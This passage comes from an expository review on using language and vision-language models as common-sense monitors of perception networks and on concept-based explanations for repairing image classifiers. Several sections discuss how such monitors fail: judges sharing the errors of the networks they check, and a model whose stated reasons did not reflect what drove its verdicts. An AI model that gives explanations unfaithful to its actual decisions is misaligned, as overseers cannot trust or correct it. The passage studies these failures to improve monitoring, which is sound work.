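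With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 51 per cent, o1 46 and Claude 43. The five open models, from the Llama 3.2, LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL families, scored between 25 and 37 per cent. The best result with any prompt was 57 per cent, from GPT-4o reasoning in several steps. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues identified the oddities for the models and asked them to explain why they were odd, every model explained more than 80 per cent of them correctly. The models had most of the relevant knowledge but often failed to apply it to what was in the picture.

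Many of GPT-4o's false reports with the plain prompt came from misperception, such as reporting a missing chair at a table where every place had one. About half came from bad reasoning or missing knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL made this second kind of mistake when it flagged a star beside the "1" button in a lift, a common mark for the ground floor.

The third study, *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), concerns explanation alone. It pairs 1,015 images with outcomes that don't seem to fit them. For example, an image of blackened bananas is paired with somebody enjoying banana bread, and a good answer explains that overripe bananas are suitable for baking. Son and colleagues tested Gemma 3, InternVL2.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-3.5-vision, Phi-4-multimodal, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-4o compared the models' explanations with human ones that it had polished. Without worked examples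 in the prompt, it preferred the models' explanations in 23 to 42 per cent of cases. With five relevant examples, the rate for Phi-4-multimodal reached 62 per cent on odd images and 66 per cent on ordinary images with odd outcomes.

None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026. Newer models may well notice more, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks were hard than of what a monitor could do now.

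### Real scenes that look unreasonable

Every oddity in CAVE really happened, so a monitor that rejected unreasonable descriptions would reject true ones. A trained model can add to these errors by treating one culture's habits as universal. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found four anomalies in CAVE, their own collection, that might seem odd only from a Western point of view, and GPT-4o flagged all four.

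The slow stage asks whether a scene is dangerous, which avoids some of this trouble because the car can slow down without first deciding that the elephant is imaginary. Models that can explain oddities, like those tested on the bananas, could also withdraw false alarms, but they could excuse real faults too. One ordinary image in Son and colleagues' collection shows a backpack on a bench. The stated outcome is that the police arrested someone, and the human explanation is that a stranger hid drugs in the bag. A model that can invent such a story could also explain a walking mailbox by suggesting that somebody is wheeling it home on a trolley. The monitor should accept that caption only if there is evidence of the trolley.

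### A verdict without a rule

The reasons that Gilpin's monitor printed for the walking hamburger made the false triple easy to find. A language model's reasons are harder to use. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that text-davinci-003 often imitated the reasoning in the worked example instead of analysing the scene. In one case it failed to flag a stop sign on a billboard, and its stated reason was that the car should recognise and obey stop signs. In another scene it raised an alarm about "a building by the road", although the same description caused no alarm elsewhere.

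Changing the order of the objects in the prompt reversed both verdicts. Neither explanation mentioned the order, so neither faithfully explained the model's decision. An engineer can't repair such a monitor by deleting a false statement. She can reword the prompt or add an example, but then has to repeat all the tests, because nobody can predict which other verdicts will change.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

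A judge that works from text inherits the detector's mistakes through the list of objects. Giving the judge the image itself avoids this, but the judge may then make the same mistake independently. The share of images in which an absurd error gets through is

P(network wrong) × P(judge accepts, given that the network is wrong).

Suppose a network makes 100 absurd errors in 10,000 images, and a second network, used as a judge, misses 5 per cent of the errors that engineers plant to test it. If the judge does equally well on the real errors, it will miss five. But if both networks were trained on similar images, both may mistake a mailbox for a person because of the same reflection. If they share half of the errors in this way, the judge will miss those 50, and engineers could not have predicted this from its score on planted errors.

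There are reasons to expect some overlap between the judge's errors and the network's. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that vision-language models tend to hallucinate the most probable content of an image, which is a serious weakness in a judge of improbable scenes. The judge and the network may also be built on the same model. OWL-ViT, for example, is built on CLIP, so a judge that used CLIP to check it would not be fully independent. To measure the overlap, engineers would need to collect the network's real mistakes. They could then plant other errors that people find equally absurd and compare how often the judge misses each kind.

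A related bias can affect how models judge explanations. Son and colleagues had people repeat part of GPT-4o's evaluation on 50 odd images and 50 ordinary ones. For the odd images, people preferred Phi-4's explanation in 32 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o preferred it in 62 per cent of cases on the full test set. For the ordinary images, the figures were 56 and 66 per cent. The human samples are small, but an engineer who relied on GPT-4o alone would have thought Phi-4's explanations much more convincing than people did.

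### Letting the model propose the rules

A language model can also write rules in advance for a symbolic reasoner, a program that applies them mechanically to reach a verdict. Loukas and colleagues describe earlier work on video that partly follows this approach, in which language models derive rules from normal footage and a system then applies them to detect anomalies. A language model could have helped with the slowest step in building Gilpin's driving monitor, turning sentences from the driver's manual into 90 usable rules.

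For the truck, a model might propose this rule:

(x, isA, traffic light) ∧ (x, on, y) ∧ (y, isA, vehicle) ⇒ ignore x

The reasoner can check whether the rule contradicts any other, then run it on recorded scenes where the right answer is known. Suppose one recording shows roadworks with temporary traffic lights mounted on a trailer. If the trailer counts as a vehicle, the rule would make a car ignore a working signal, and the test would reveal this before anyone installed the rule. An engineer could then add the condition that y is moving. Every verdict about such lights would then come from a rule she could read and correct, and the order of the objects would make no difference.

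However, the reasoner can check only whether a rule conflicts with other rules or with the recordings, not whether it is true. The claim that food is an animal could have passed this check until someone tested it on a hamburger. The rules would still depend on a detector to report that the lights were on a truck. They would also apply only to situations the language model had been used to write rules for in advance, so some of the coverage that made a trained model attractive would be lost. A car could keep part of that coverage by applying the tested rules first and calling the language model only for scenes that no rule covers, if it can drive safely while it waits for the answer.

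## Do concept explanations help people repair a faulty network?

A monitor can reject an absurd output, but it doesn't repair the network. An explanation made of concepts such as "grass" or "snow" could help someone find the cause of a mistake, choose a repair and check that it worked. Researchers have mostly measured how well these explanations help people find the cause.

### What an explanation is worth to the person making the repair

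Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The evaluator lists the possible actions a and the possible states of the world s, estimates how likely each state is, and chooses a utility u(a, s) that scores each action in each state. With information V, the best possible decision-maker scores on average

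R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V] ].

That is, the decision-maker takes the best action for each thing V might reveal, and the evaluator averages the resulting scores. The difference between this average and the best score without any information is the most an explanation could add.

When engineers are choosing how to repair a network, the natural utility is the repaired network's performance. Suppose a cow classifier is 70 per cent accurate, and its errors are equally likely to come from grass in the training pictures or from wrong labels. The right repair would raise accuracy to 90 per cent, and the wrong one would leave it at 70. Engineers who guess will average 80, so an explanation can add at most 10 points. If they choose correctly 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 70 per cent with one, the explanation adds 2 points, raising the average from 82 to 84. Guo and colleagues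 call this the explanation's behavioural value, meaning the effect that providing it has on what people achieve.

They also prove that an explanation computed from an input and a prediction does not help an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can only help people who cannot extract all the information themselves, so it matters to test explanations on people. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. But those studies concerned people using a model's predictions, and the results might be different for engineers repairing the model.

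### From a mistake to a suspected concept

*CommonsenseVIS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes how three specialists in language processing, one of them a co-author, looked for faults in language models. They usually started with the wrong answers and worked out by hand what knowledge each question required. Then they used feature attribution to see which words had affected the answer, and edited the question to test their guesses. They found this tedious and hard to extend to a large dataset.

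*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) presents an automatic method for finding concepts that may have caused an image classifier's mistake. The method looks for a small change in concepts that would have corrected the mistake. It needs access to the network's internal activity but not to its training data.

The user first assembles a library of concepts, with about 100 pictures that show each concept and 100 that do not. Abid and colleagues used 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. Let b(x) be the network's internal features for image x, and let t be the last part of the network, which turns those features into an answer. For each concept, the program finds the boundary that best separates the features of the two sets of pictures. It then computes the concept's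 vector cᵢ, which is perpendicular to that boundary and scaled so that adding one unit of it to b(x) adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the example pictures.

For a misclassified image with the correct label y, the program then chooses a weight wᵢ for each concept to minimise

L(y, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β‖w‖, with wᵢ between a lower and an upper limit.

The first term is small when the altered features produce the correct label. The other two terms penalise large changes and changes to many concepts at once. The limits prevent the program from adding a concept that is already in the picture, removing one that is absent, or adding more of a concept than any example picture contains.

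Suppose the network labels a cow on a beach as a camel. "Cow" beats "camel" whenever 3·grass + spots is greater than 1.5, and the photograph has neither grass nor spots. Adding slightly more than half a unit of grass would correct the answer. Spots alone would take more than 1.5 units, but the limit is 1, so the program gives its highest weight to "grass". The engineer can then use common sense to see that the label shouldn't depend on grass, since a cow can stand on a beach.

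Unlike a heat map, the method can point to grass that is missing from the photograph. This helps people find shortcuts they didn't suspect, provided that the library contains the concept or something close to it. Because a single mistake may be a fluke, Abid and colleagues also offer a version that finds one set of weights for a batch of mistakes by averaging the first term over the images. A large weight on a concept in this version may indicate a recurring fault.

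To test the method, they trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal. In each network's training images, one kind appeared only with a particular object or setting, the planted concept. The network trained with dogs only in snow recognised 76 per cent of dogs in snow and 12 per cent of dogs elsewhere. For each network, they explained 50 mistakes on images without the planted concept. The method ranked that concept in its top three for an average of 95 per cent of the mistakes, compared with 2 per cent for concepts picked at random. The lowest figure was 70 per cent, for the network trained with dogs only on grass. A simpler version that tried one concept at a time reached 91 per cent, so most of the success came from having suitable concepts rather than from optimising them together.

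Abid and colleagues also explained the same images using a network with no planted correlation. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the concept never reached the top three, which is the desired result. But "water" reached the top three for 66 per cent of the bird images, and in one scenario "horse" did for half the dog images. These could be false alarms, or the network may have learned similar correlations from ordinary photographs. Testing the network on edited pictures would help distinguish between these explanations.

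The method also depends on a person to interpret its output. When Abid and colleagues removed "bed" from the library, the method returned concepts such as "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard" for the network that had seen dogs only with beds, and most people could guess from these that beds were the problem. On photographs of skin diseases, it sometimes returned "ashcan", probably because that concept's vector resembled some texture of skin. Abid and colleagues advise users to discard such suggestions. That is sensible for "ashcan", but a spurious correlation can look just as irrelevant, so a user who discards every odd suggestion may miss the fault.

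The method produced plausible findings on medical networks. One skin classifier had trained on 259 examples of allergic contact dermatitis on light skin and only 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 mistakes on dark-skinned patients, "dark skin type" was one of the three concepts whose removal would have helped most to correct the prediction. The obvious repair is to collect more pictures of dark skin. Abid and colleagues left user studies and the effect on repairs to future work, so their results show that the method can locate some faults, but not how useful this is by Guo and colleagues' test.

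Common sense about language is harder to represent with a library of pictures. The sentence "take an umbrella when it rains" relies on the unstated fact that people use umbrellas for protection from rain, but feature attribution can only score words in the text. CommonsenseVIS therefore retrieves triples from ConceptNet that link the concepts in a question to its answer. It compares them with the words that SHAP scores as important to the model, and summarises the results by concept and relation over the whole dataset. An engineer might find that a model does badly on questions about where things are usually located. She can then alter individual questions to probe the model, and select the ones it gets wrong for targeted model editing.

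A match between SHAP's words and a triple suggests, but does not prove, that the model used the relation in the triple. A model can give weight to "umbrella" and "rain" because the two words often occur together, without using any information about what umbrellas are for. ConceptNet also suits CommonsenseQA, the dataset that Wang and colleagues chose, unusually well, because four of the five answer options for each question come from ConceptNet. They conclude from a user study that the system helps specialists to analyse a model's reasoning systematically and at scale. That makes it more practical than inspecting questions one by one, but it does not show that the system improves the model's answers to new questions.

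### Can people predict what the network will do?

Before someone can choose a good repair, she needs a roughly correct idea of how the network behaves. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured this after simplifying a network's last layer. In an ordinary image classifier, that layer may combine 2,048 internal features to score each class. They kept the features and fitted a new last layer with very few nonzero weights. For a simple numerical prediction, the method chooses weights β and a constant β₀ to minimise

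(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[ ½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁ ],

where X holds the features of N examples and y the correct values. The first part measures the error, and the part in brackets penalises large weights. The last term, the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, pushes many of them to exactly zero. Raising λ makes the layer sparser and usually less accurate.

On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for a reasonably accurate layer. Wong and colleagues then restricted each layer to its ten most heavily weighted features, or removed those ten and kept the rest:

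| Last layer | Accuracy with all features | With the top ten only | Without the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

Someone who inspects the features with the ten largest weights in the ordinary layer can easily be misled, because the network remains fairly accurate without them. With the sparse layer, the network's predictions depend mostly on the ten features with the largest weights.

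People were also better at predicting the network's behaviour when it had a sparse layer. Annotators saw pictures representing five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the network would match most strongly with that class. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent for the ordinary one; guessing would give 33.3. Unlike the 54 testers who judged animal classifiers partly by whether the breeds were right, these annotators did not know the class and so could not rely on the correct answer. This is good evidence that the explanation conveyed something about the network, although people still chose wrongly more than a third of the time with the sparse layer.

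Wong and colleagues also showed annotators misclassified images, along with the feature that had contributed most to the wrong class. Annotators found that feature in the image 71 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random feature. In one case the feature showed red tips, and Wong and colleagues suggest adding pictures of maracas without red tips to the training data. They did not report retraining the network to test this.

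Ratings of an explanation are weaker evidence than predictions, because people may rate an explanation highly just for sounding plausible. Xie and colleagues asked 50 people how much the explanations from their two-level concept network helped them understand its classifications. The average rating was 3.39 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for an earlier concept network.

### Changing the network

A repair can be as small as changing two weights. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a network labeled a photograph of a bell tower "church" because of the concept "a bell". They reduced the weight from "a bell" to "church" and increased the weight from "a bell" to "bell tower", which corrected the answer. The edit affects every picture with a bell, including pictures of churches.

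Xie and colleagues consider the benefit of such debugging hard to measure systematically, because the choice of concept is subjective and depends on the task and the user's expertise. They therefore illustrate it with examples and leave a standard measure to future work. Comparing whole methods is indeed difficult, but anyone can measure the effect of a single edit on a fresh test set. If the new weights correct 12 pictures of bell towers but misclassify 9 pictures of churches that the network had previously got right, the network gains three correct answers. If they misclassify 15 such pictures, even a sensible-looking edit has made the network worse.

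Wong and colleagues corrected over 30 per cent of the sparse network's mistakes on ImageNet by setting a single internal feature to zero for each one. The same caution applies to this result. Someone has to know that an answer is wrong and find the troublesome feature for that image. Removing the feature permanently could spoil other answers that depend on it.

A study of online comments shows why repairs need testing. One language model had learned to treat words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities as signs of a toxic comment, and developers had trained a second model to avoid this bias. Wong and colleagues gave the second model a sparse last layer and inspected the words that activated its features. Identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but the bias had reversed, and they made up 43 per cent of the words shown for features that indicated a harmless comment.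 Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding "christianity" to the end of comments that the model had correctly labelled toxic, which changed the label to non-toxic 74 per cent of the time. With the original last layer, the label changed 62 per cent of the time, so the second model already had the fault that the sparse layer revealed.

That explanation showed that a repair had failed, but a person still had to notice that a religion should not make an insult harmless. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, tried to get this kind of judgement from ConceptNet. For each scene, they kept the concepts that ConceptNet relates to it and that also occur in labelled photographs of it. The core concepts of a bedroom, for example, include a bed, a nightstand, a lamp and a wall. They also made a second list for each scene, which favours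 concepts that distinguish it from other scenes.

They then matched the concepts to neurons, the individual units inside the network. For each image, the program finds the region where a neuron is most active and compares it with regions that people have labelled with names such as "bed" or "lamp". The matching score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A neuron can be named after a concept it matches only loosely, as with the paper's example of a neuron that detects water, which scores only 0.14.

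Consistency is the fraction of a scene's core concepts that the neurons match in an image, or |M ∩ K| / |K|, where M is the set of matched concepts and K is the set of core concepts. Suppose the neurons match an armchair, a floor and a wall in a photograph of a bedroom but miss the bed. If a bedroom has seven core concepts, including those three, its consistency is 3/7, or 43 per cent. If a utility room has four, including the floor and wall but not the armchair, its consistency is 50 per cent, which would help explain why the network classified the photograph as a utility room. The wrong scene scored higher than the right one for 78 per cent of the network's mistakes with the broader lists, but for only about half with the more specific lists.

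Guan and colleagues used the core concepts to change the classifier in three ways:

| Change | Reported gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Switch off the 20 neurons that most often match concepts outside the core list | About 1.3% |
| Retrain the network to predict core concepts as well as scenes | 3.27% |
| Train a new classifier on the network's internal features and the overlap scores | 14.15 points, from 52.96% to 67.11% |

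Switching off neurons that matched many core concepts lowered accuracy, which suggests that the matching identifies neurons that matter. The more specific lists worked better for repairs, even though the broader ones explained the mistakes better. The explanation that best accounts for past mistakes is therefore not necessarily the best one to use for repairs.

The third change produced the paper's headline improvement of over 26 per cent, relative to the starting accuracy. On a second dataset, the same change raised accuracy only from 29.26 to 32.27 per cent. The large gain is also hard to attribute to common sense. Guan and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on the internal features alone, so some of the improvement may have come from training a new classifier. They also define the overlap scores using people's labels for the objects in each image. If they computed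 the scores for test images the same way, the new classifier received information that it would not have when deployed.

The first two results are smaller but easier to interpret as repairs guided by ConceptNet. But no engineer used the explanations to decide what to change. These gains came from an automatic procedure, so they do not show whether reading "bed" and "nightstand" would help a person make a better repair.

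### Repairs that need no concept explanation

A concept-based repair may be unnecessary if a simpler method works as well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five methods for repairing image classifiers that relied on a spurious correlation. Two of the methods use a concept vector like those in Abid and colleagues' library.

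The first, P-ClArC, suppresses the concept everywhere. If a is an image's internal features, v is a concept vector of length 1, and z is the average of the features for images without the concept, it replaces a with

a′ = a + (v·z − v·a)v.

Suppose an image of a cow scores 0.8 along the "grass" vector, while images without grass average 0.1. The repair changes 0.8 to 0.1 and leaves the features in all other directions unchanged. If the vector also captures part of what makes a cow look like a cow, the repair removes that too. It also suppresses grass for classes such as "lawn", where grass is legitimate evidence. The second method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty for responding to the concept, and can limit the penalty to selected classes.

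The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses edited pictures instead of a concept vector. A program changes each training picture just enough to change the network's prediction. For example, it might turn the grass under a cow into sand, so that the network predicts "camel". A teacher, ideally a human expert, looks at the new picture and confirms that it still shows a cow. The program then adds the picture to the training data with that label and retrains the network. The teacher supplies the common sense, but only has to recognise the cow, not work out that the grass was the problem.

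The remaining two methods use no explanation. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced set, with equal numbers of cows and camels on grass and on sand. Group DRO gives more weight during training to whichever of these groups the network performs worst on. Both methods need each image to be labelled with its group, as do the two concept-vector methods.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the test difficult, with little data and extremely strong spurious correlations. They found that explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and that CFKD was the most consistently effective. This is the best evidence here that explanations can lead to better repairs, because it compares them with serious alternatives. The result gives less support to named concepts, since CFKD relies on edited pictures. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an unconnected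 group would help.

The conditions also favoured some methods over others. If the smallest group contains five pictures, a balanced set of four groups can contain only 20, very few for retraining even one layer. With more pictures of cows on beaches, deep feature reweighting might do well enough to make the explanation unnecessary. CFKD can work even when the training data contain no cows on beaches, because it creates such pictures.

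Group labels pose a more basic problem, because an engineer must already suspect the grass to sort pictures by whether they contain it. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy, the method of grouping heat maps that uncovered watermarks in ImageNet, but it struggled with complex features and very small groups. A validation set with hardly any cows on beaches is also an unreliable guide to which repair has worked. A method like Abid and colleagues' could help by suggesting which groups to look for, but none of these studies tested it together with a repair that uses group labels.

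Delzer and Bender's comparison satisfies half of Guo and colleagues' test, because it measures the performance of the repaired networks. It does not measure how much an explanation improves an engineer's choice of repair, and in large experiments an unbiased model can replace CFKD's human teacher. The other studies' results do not complete the test either. A trial could do so by giving one randomly chosen group of engineers the misclassified pictures and another group the same pictures with a concept explanation. Both groups would have the same time and budget to repair the network, and the researchers would compare the repaired networks on new pictures, including many of cows on beaches. Random assignment would also address much of Xie and colleagues' concern about expertise, because the groups would be equally expert on average.
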